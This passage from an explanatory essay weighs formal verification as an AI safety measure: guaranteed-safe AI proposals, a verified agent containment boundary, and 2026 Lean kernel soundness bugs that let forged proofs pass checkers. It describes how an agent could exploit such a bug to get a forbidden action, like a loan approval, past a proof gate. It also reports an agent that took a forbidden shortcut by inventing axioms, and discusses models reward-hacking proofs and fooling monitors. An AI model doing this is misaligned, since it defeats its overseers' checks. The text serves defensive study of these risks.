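This is correct for a completely described computer with finitely many states, because checking every state would itself be a proof, though perhaps an impossibly long one. The conclusion doesn't carry over to machines in the physical world, where a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are incomplete. If the axioms about a drone leave out the wind, nobody can prove that it stays on course, even when it flies indoors in still air.

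Their forecast about software has held up better. In 2023 they wrote that AI could not yet verify code without human help but probably would be able to soon. By late 2026, AI agents had written millions of lines of proof about Signal's cryptography and about open-source libraries.

### What ARIA funded

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, had three parts: a common language and platform for world models and proofs, machine learning to help experts build the models, and applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine-learning part. That work was due to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

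Late in 2025 ARIA shifted away from this plan and expanded the work on the language and platform. It now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in those fields design the systems they want to prove things about, so they have a far better description of them than anyone has of a human body.

### Proofs about models and facts about bodies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, argued in 2024 that formal proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. NASA engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

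To prove that a virus is harmless, someone would have to model the body and measure its actual state, and Dickson doubts that anyone will soon do either. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can take years to cause harm. Measurement is also far behind, since mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

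Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow for uncertainty.

An older objection is easier to answer. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This is convincing, since a new theory of quantum gravity would not change how a chip behaves. The harder problem is using physics to model cells and people.

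The main reply to Dickson is that a guarantee needs a model to be cautious, not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. One of the proposal's co-authors has applied this idea to viruses. One would test every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anybody. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they too have to enter cells.

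This answers the objection that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough, but the co-author concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current methods. The test would also prove a narrower property than Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably safe for humans". For example, it would not detect a gene for a toxin, because a toxin can do harm without a virus entering a cell.

When the model includes people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. A wider range is more cautious but can rule out useful actions. If it lets a pedestrian step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be provably safe only when parked. If the range is narrower, the proof assumes that pedestrians will stay within it.

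### What a guarantee with an error rate is worth

Supporters also reply that critics wrongly assume a guarantee must be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps according to the model. Then:

probability of staying safe in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

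This requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step even after all earlier steps have gone well. For an AI that acts once a minute, the formula guarantees at least these probabilities:

| Chance of a model error at each step | Safe for a day | Safe for a week | Safe for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86.6% | 36.5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.0% | 59.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

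The table shows why supporters want short approval periods. But a new proof every day doesn't by itself reduce the yearly risk, because the 365 daily risks add up to the same total. The yearly risk falls only if someone also uses each renewal to find and correct errors in the model.

The formula allows for degrees of assurance, which answers the charge that the only choice is between certainty and a guess. But ε is itself a premise, and small values are very hard to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure, if nothing else is known about it. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the standard for critical failures in airliners.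 Good independent reasons to expect no faults can extend what the evidence supports about tenfold. Aircraft engineers have such reasons because they understand almost completely how their systems work.

Testing also measures how often the model is wrong in ordinary use. An AI that searches for the best plan according to the model may choose one that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. The real ε could then be much higher than the measured one. The runtime monitor would catch some of these errors, but only those that show up before the damage is done. It can hand a car to a backup controller, but it can't reverse the release of a virus.

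A moderate probability is also of little use for some dangers. Dickson points out that a 1% chance of a DNA machine producing a dangerous pathogen is not reassuring when attackers are trying to misuse the machine.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. Supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to list the threats and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem, and describes the proposal for DNA machines as a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

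Omohundro has since said that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably refuse to make any others, so the machine would not judge whether a sequence is safe. Engineers could plausibly build such a machine. The proof would establish that a sequence is on the list, but the safety of every sequence on the list would be a premise, just as the payroll company's honesty was for Ana's lender. As Hatfield-Dodds said, this moves the biological difficulty from the proof to the board.

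Moving the decision to a board can still be worthwhile, because a board can take months over a sequence and publish its reasons, whereas many of today's machines make whatever their users request. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models on similar grounds. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but not to believe that they are true or to call a result that depends on them "guaranteed".

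They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The AI's own understanding might also be in a form that no human could audit.

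Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. This is a problem for anyone who wants a proof about the neural network itself, but it doesn't affect a gate that checks the model's outputs, which is what the 2024 proposal mainly relies on. Another objection is that ordinary verified code will not match machine learning at what it does best. That remains a serious difficulty for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks.

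Supporters have also narrowed their aims. The co-author who proposed the virus test now recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it a poor fit for chatbots. This largely answers the charge that the approach is unworkable, but it gives up the claim that made the approach attractive, which was that it could make general AI safe. The case for urgency rests on general AI that deals with people in open-ended ways. Securing a power grid would help protect it from dangerous AI but would not make the AI itself safe.

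### Proving only the boundary

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) avoid almost all modelling of the outside world. Their proof covers the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's choices into actions such as reading a file. It treats the AI as a procedure that may choose any action the framework offers, so the result doesn't depend on how capable or hostile the AI is.

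Let aᵢ be the AI's choice at step i, sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ the framework's state before and after it, and eᵢ the resulting event at the boundary, such as a file read. If Π is the policy, the theorem states:

for every sequence of choices a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The proof first shows that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy whatever the AI chooses. It then shows that every step of a more detailed model matches a step of the simplified one, so the detailed model obeys the policy too. When the AI chooses something forbidden, the framework produces an event that has no effect.

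Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using the verification language Dafny. Their version reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny checked each part in under three seconds.

The theorem protects a real system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through this boundary. If the agent can also reach the internet through an ordinary Python call, the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does there. The proof also doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, just as lean-zip's proof didn't cover the memory error in Lean's runtime. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox.

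The boundary must also be narrow, because if the approved tools include a general command line, the agent can do almost anything with a permitted call. No policy of this kind can require the agent's messages to be truthful, since the framework doesn't interpret them.

### A safety property about an empty list

The AI inside the framework can't weaken the guarantee, but the people who deploy it also depend on whoever wrote the specification. Here that was largely AI, because Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specification and the proof. They worried that a model that could see the framework's code would describe what the code already did and call that safe, so they hid the code while the model derived the safety properties. For comparison, they repeated the process with the code visible.

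One of their two test programs looked up documents before answering questions, and the template for safety properties had no field for some of the data it used. With the code hidden, the model used an existing field as a substitute, and the property still tested something. With the code visible, the model recognised the mismatch and left the field empty. In simplified form, the safety property was then:

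∀x ∈ record: allowed(x), where record = ∅

Everything in an empty record is allowed, so the property was vacuous, like the payment rule that no amount could trigger.

Dafny accepted the proof. The specification had also passed three tests for bad specifications, including one for vacuity, because the tests examined a different part of the proof. The version with the code hidden avoided the mistake, but two programs are too few to show that it always would. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to confirm that each safety property applies to at least one situation that can arise.

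### What the impossibility result assumes

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that it is mathematically impossible to certify a general AI as safe. The argument starts from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to programs that rewrite themselves, concluding that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

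These results assume an AI that can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. They also assume a verifier that must never be wrong, must recognise every safe system and must work quickly. A gate that requires proofs may block some safe actions, so it does not have to recognise every safe case. Engineers can also choose to build only programs they can verify. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as lean-zip's main theorem.

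Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. The paper states that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take too long to be practical. It also notes that the result about self-modification may not apply if the AI can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. The conclusion that only "narrow" AI can have lasting certification depends partly on the paper's definition, which counts a system as general only while it keeps changing what it computes. By that definition, a model that outperformed people at every task would be narrow if nobody updated it.

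The paper overgeneralizes when it claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited sample of behaviour, so that a system can always misbehave outside the sample. This is true of testing, but a proof can cover infinitely many cases in a few lines, as the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even does. The PocketFlow theorem likewise covers action sequences of any length.

The impossibility result therefore does not rule out a fixed gate with limited rules, such as the travel agency's Airlock, but it counts against any plan to certify an AI once and then let it rewrite itself freely. The same problem would arise if an agent could rewrite its own gate. A policy can forbid this, as long as every route to the gate's code passes through the boundary.

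## The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026

An agent that can't rewrite its gate may still get past it if the gate's proof checker accepts a false proof. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second, separately written checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Lean's developers released a fix on the day they received the report. But between 22 July and 14 September, they had to fix eight flaws that let false proofs through, and people had found at least five of them with the help of AI.

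### One kernel behind many proofs

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that formal proofs have so many steps that a computer generally has to check them. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Nobody can read it all, so mathematicians who accept the theorem on the basis of this proof depend on Lean's kernel to have checked it correctly.

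Software projects also depend on the kernel. According to Lean's website, AWS uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, the rule language behind its gateway for AI agents. The Airlock and the trading design would go further and run Lean's checker on every action. AI developers also use the kernel to train and rank their models. Google DeepMind rewarded its mathematical Olympiad system for proofs that Lean accepted, and a public Lean leaderboard checks AI systems' solutions automatically. An error in the kernel can affect all these users at once. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

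A soundness bug is also worse than most bugs because a single false statement is enough to prove any other. Suppose that a bug lets an agent prove only that 0 = 1, which seems to have nothing to do with loans. Ana's income is now 2,400 euros a month and she needs 3,300. The agent can continue:

1. 0 = 1, by exploiting the bug.
2. 0 = 900, after multiplying both sides by 900.
3. 2,400 = 3,300, after adding 2,400 to both sides.
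4. Therefore 2,400 ≥ 3,300, and Ana qualifies.

The same method works for claims without numbers. If 0 = 1 is true, so is the statement "0 = 1, or the contract lets the agent send the passport to a stranger". Ordinary arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is false, so the second half follows. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) therefore counts a proof as assurance only in a system that is consistent, meaning free of contradictions.

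### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one rule is applied repeatedly. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained none of the placeholders that make Lean assume a result (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also did not depend on any axioms, so the usual audit found nothing wrong (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2 (de Moura, 2026).

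The bug was in how the kernel handles definitions of new types. These definitions can be nested, as when a family tree is defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel replaces a nested definition with a simpler auxiliary one and checks that. Some containers also take an argument that their contents don't use. For example, a container for sums of money might have a currency label but store only numbers. The unused argument disappeared from the auxiliary definition, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could use a meaningless expression as that argument and derive a contradiction from it.

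Ordinary Lean code wouldn't trigger this bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, checks the label and rejects a meaningless one. But a Lean file can contain a *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes the file, and a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

Lean's recommended protection against dishonest files is a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and confirms that this data proves the statement in a separate, trusted file. This stops a metaprogram from tampering with the checker. But here the bad definition was in the exported data, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked against comparator.

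De Moura stresses that the fault was a programming mistake and not a hole in Lean's logic. This matters to logicians because the repair did not change what counts as a valid proof, but it makes no difference to a gate, which relies on the program rather than the logic it is supposed to follow.

Brossard pointed out that certification schemes for security products and aircraft software accept formal proofs as evidence, so anyone who had used Lean for that purpose would have to recheck the proofs. Brossard rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10 (high), while NVD's *CVE-2026-72844*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 6.8 (medium). Such scores are a poor guide for a gate, where the damage depends on what a forged proof would let an agent do.

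### Two bugs in two checkers

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. People run nanoda because the official kernel might have a bug, so its acceptance of the proof was more surprising than the kernel's.

Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. Some expressions extract one part of a structured object, such as the street from an address, and name the object's type. Nanoda did not check that this name was correct, so it could accept an expression that extracted a "street" from something that wasn't an address. Kumar's proof had an expression of this kind exactly where the official kernel skipped the check.

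Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report and several days before Kumar published the proof. Anyone running the newest nanoda could therefore have rejected the proof on the day it appeared.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the official design. Carneiro is working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura expects that finishing the relevant part would have exposed the bug.

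| Checker | Relation to the kernel bug | Kumar's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before 4.32.2 | Had it | Accepted |
| Nanoda, a week old | Did not have it, but had an unrelated bug | Accepted |
| Lean4lean | Had copied it | Open to the same attack |
| Official kernel from 4.32.2 | Fixed | Would reject it |
| Nanoda, up to date | Never had it, and the unrelated bug was fixed | Would reject it |

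Two unrelated bugs became known within days of each other. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find bugs like these.

### Whether the checkers had a shared blind spot

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue instead that nanoda failed because of "shared architectural blind spots", and cite Paulson (2026), *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Two days before the postmortem came out, Paulson had written that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error. The postmortem then identified the two bugs and concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both checkers up to date.

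The postmortem is right about the Collatz proof, because nanoda performed the check that the official kernel left out. But its conclusion is a little too optimistic. "Two distinct bugs" is reassuring only if proofs go wrong by accident, since someone who wants to deceive both checkers can look for a bug in each and combine them.

DeMillo and Lipton's phrase does fit other cases, such as the July bug that lean4lean copied. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes another, the September bug, which was among those OpenAI reported. Before the kernel takes a component out of certain objects, it has to determine whether they are proofs or ordinary data. When it could not, it treated the object as ordinary data instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would not have. Neither checker seems to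 have had both bugs.

Paulson's own objection is stronger. As of 30 July, he did not know of any case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared such checkers to a spare car that is towed everywhere and turns out not to work either. There is now at least a partial counterexample. OpenAI's agent used another of the reported bugs to build two false proofs that got past the official kernel, and nanoda rejected both. The proofs were deliberate tests that nobody had tried to pass off as genuine.

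DeMillo and Lipton also fear a "Single Point of Collapse". If one false theorem entered a library that everybody uses, people could derive anything from it, and the large number of AI proofs makes such an error harder to notice. The logic is sound, but mathematicians can recheck a library when they learn of a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. A false theorem that relied on the old bug would fail this check, and its authors could withdraw it. The danger is more serious for a gate that approves payments, because rechecking last week's proofs would show which payments it should have blocked but wouldn't recover the money.

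### Eight routes in eight weeks

The Collatz bug was the second of the summer. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July. The developers then checked the kernel more thoroughly after the Collatz case. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Most are precautions, but five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more soundness bugs.

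| Release | New soundness bugs fixed | What would have stopped an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | 1 | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | 1 | An up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator alone |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | 3 | Comparator for two of them, an external checker such as nanoda for the third |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | 3 | Nanoda for two of them, probably lean4lean for the third |

Comparator stopped three of the eight attacks, because those three needed a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Stopping the other five required a second checker without the same fault.

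The bugs were quite different. One of Selsam's came from a shortcut meant to save time. When the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it recorded that A equals C. This is valid for true equality, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons came before it. This let a carefully built definition get past the other checks. The developers replaced the shortcut with a plain list of the pairs already compared.

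Another bug, like the overflow that the attack on lean-zip exposed, was in the runtime, so reading the kernel's own code would not have revealed it. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and deletes the object when none remain. The counter had 32 bits and wrapped around if it got too high. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this overflow to make Lean delete an object that was still in use, then exploit the resulting memory error to produce a false proof.

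Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. In an AI-assisted search, Stérin found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, the checker that Anthropic used for its 123 libraries, and none in Lean. This is little evidence that Lean is safer, since other people found bugs in it the same year. Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, reports that people have found soundness bugs there too and doesn't rule out another. Switching a gate to a different proof assistant would therefore still leave it exposed to bugs, though different ones.

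All three of Selsam's bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who uses Lean to check honest work is very unlikely to run into one by accident. But an AI agent trying to get an action past a gate chooses the input and can try again after each failure. De Moura expects more bugs of this kind. "This is going to keep happening," he said of the Collatz case, in a comment quoted by Brossard.

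### A false proof that used the compiler

Another false proof appeared around August, this time of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, but the proof was invalid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the security company found the proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean can establish the result of a calculation in two ways. The kernel can compute it from the definitions, or Lean can compile the calculation, run it and trust the program's answer. The second way is much faster, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

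Trail of Bits found a text-extraction function whose logical definition and compiled version disagreed. If the caller asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't, and this contradiction was enough to prove Fermat's theorem.

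The kernel worked correctly. It accepted the compiled program's answer as an axiom, and Lean includes that axiom when it lists the axioms the proof depends on. A gate can block such proofs by allowing only axioms from a short approved list. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

The Collatz proof showed that checking the axiom list doesn't reveal a soundness bug in the kernel. Other automatic audits can fail too. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, presented an earlier false proof of Fermat's theorem that passed SafeVerify, a tool for vetting Lean proofs from untrusted sources.

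### A bet on whether experts would be deceived

Nobody seems to have been taken in by these proofs for long. Two specialists in formal methods disagree about whether that will last, and in September 2026 they bet $256 on it. The one who expects a deception wins if, within a year, all of the following happens:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
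- It takes them at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, because it exploits a weakness in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.

They agree on more than the bet suggests. Both expect people to find more soundness bugs, and both expect AI models to cheat.

The pessimist argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained with rewards regularly find ways to get the reward without doing the task. A model that had learned to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring would probably also be good at fooling people. The pessimist also draws on a background in computer security, where attackers keep finding methods nobody had thought to defend against, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips.

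The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for Mathlib, replies that an exploit is hard to hide. A proof exported by comparator is plain data that can't run code or interfere with the people examining it. They can examine it in many ways, and an exploit that works against the kernel will usually look strange in another view. For example, the front end immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean. The metaprogramming commands an attacker would need are also rare and easy to search for. The optimist worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading formal statements.

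The Collatz case mildly favours the optimist. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and Gopinathan's report, but people who looked at the proof, and even Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that, as of early December, he knew of no AI agent that had tried to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Some demonstrations had been staged to look as if an agent had done so unprompted.

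That is reassuring about the present, but the parts of the pessimist's story already exist separately. OpenAI's models can find kernel bugs when asked, and the agent that invented axioms for Signal's cryptography took a shortcut its instructions forbade. Exploiting a kernel bug is a harder shortcut of the same kind.

The pessimist might also win without a bug in Lean, since a subtly wrong statement counts. For example, the AI's trivial proof of the weakened statement of Erdős Problem 124 was valid, so a better kernel would not have helped.

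### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The optimist's worst case, an enormous proof that nobody has read, happened two months after the bet. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, based on separate tests for each thing that could have gone wrong.

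| Possible problem | How they tested for it |
|---|---|
| The library is incomplete or doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| It proves a different statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, which experts had carefully vetted |
| It relies on extra assumptions | A list of its axioms showed only Lean's three standard ones |
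| Its files contain hostile code | The checkers read an exported file that can't run anything |
| One checker has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined the same file |
| Lean's logic is itself flawed | Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a falsehood, assuming that set theory is consistent |

The last test used a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved correct under Breitner's supervision. It grew out of a checker that Breitner had asked Claude for in the summer, which was meant to justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but was too slow. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a mathematical structure in which they all hold, and no such structure exists for a contradiction.

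De Moura says con-leche can still fail because the compiler or runtime beneath it may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so a memory bug like the one in Lean's reference counter is unlikely to affect both.

This assurance is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But nearly all of the summer's bugs had to be triggered deliberately, so the kernel would probably have caught an honest mistake in con-leche's proof. Claude, which wrote the proof, could still have exploited a bug to finish it, but running other checkers on the proof can reduce that risk.

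In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the results as of late on the first evening. The official kernel and lean4lean had both accepted all 175,187 modules of the library, although five modules first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps. Nanoda had accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. The official kernel was still checking the exported version because it can use only one thread.

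The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the newest Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one type of definition in it. The con-leche result came from a newer version that supported it. By the next day, the communities also listed con-ron among the checkers that had examined the proof.

The Collatz proof got past the official kernel and an old copy of nanoda. The November checks were harder to pass, because a false proof would have had to get past those two, lean4lean and several others, including checkers with their own correctness proofs. The library was also built with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits had found, but the fault was harmless here because no step relied on compiled code, as the axiom list showed.

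Extra checkers do not help with comparing the statements, the second row of the table. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why this comparison needs separate attention in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They examined OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the written paper. Lean's acceptance of its proof is therefore no evidence that the written argument is right. If the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof still establishes it. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had settled the formal statement before the proof existed.

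A gate could copy most of this procedure. Con-leche processed nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems at about 7,500 a second, so running several checkers on the much shorter proof for a payment or a trade should take little computing time. The gate could also require plain data and a fixed list of axioms. When a checker gave no verdict, people found a newer version and tried again, which would be harder for a gate to copy. A gate that requires every checker to accept would block the action even if it were legitimate, while one that ignores a missing verdict gives an attacker a reason to write proofs that the best checker can't process.

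## Whether a second checker fails independently of the first

Running several checkers on every proof looks like a cheap way to make a gate almost infallible. If one checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and a second checker does the same, multiplication suggests that both will accept only one in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying two checkers' failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if they fail independently, meaning that one checker's failure on a proof doesn't make the other more likely to fail on it. Engineers have tested this assumption since the 1980s, first on programs written by people and recently on programs written by AI agents, and the large experiments found it false. A second checker usually helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent.

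### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a voter selects the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss with each other. The program reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

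Six versions of the program never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the published statistics imply about 126 such inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

A second version can fail on every input where the first one fails. Of the million inputs, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. Other pairs overlapped far less. Version 9 failed on 53 inputs and shared only two of those failures with any Irvine version.

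Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers measured an angle but forgot one of the two angles at which the points line up. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

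### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three former students rejected the result. They said it reflected a "casual programming process" and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults in the code, not how often programs failed on the same input. Different faults can also cause programs to fail on the same input.

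A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions then reached the same conclusion about independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The group included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can notice the disagreement and withhold a result, which he did not count as producing a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. They are right about a flight computer, which has to keep working, but a gate is different because blocking an action is often safe. Even for a gate, though, looking for disagreement doesn't help when two checkers are both wrong about a false proof. A checker can only accept or reject, so both will have accepted the proof and they won't disagree.

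In the experiment, a majority vote among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the published failure counts imply that the rate would have been about 0.000001. In 2005 Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

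### Why hard inputs spoil the multiplication

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the consequences. To apply its argument to proof checkers, suppose two checkers are picked at random from all those that competent people might write, and let θ(x) be the share of all such checkers that would wrongly accept the false proof x.

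1. For a particular x, each checker fails with probability θ(x). Nobody coordinated the two, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all the false proofs that arrive, the probability that both fail is the mean of θ².
3. The mean of any squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. If p is the mean failure rate, then:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Suppose two checkers have the same probability of missing any given false proof, and their errors on that proof are independent. If this probability averages p across all false proofs, multiplying the checkers' overall failure rates gives p². The actual chance that both miss a false proof is p² plus the variance of the probability from one proof to another. That variance is zero only if every false proof is equally hard to catch, so low failure rates alone do not make checkers independent.

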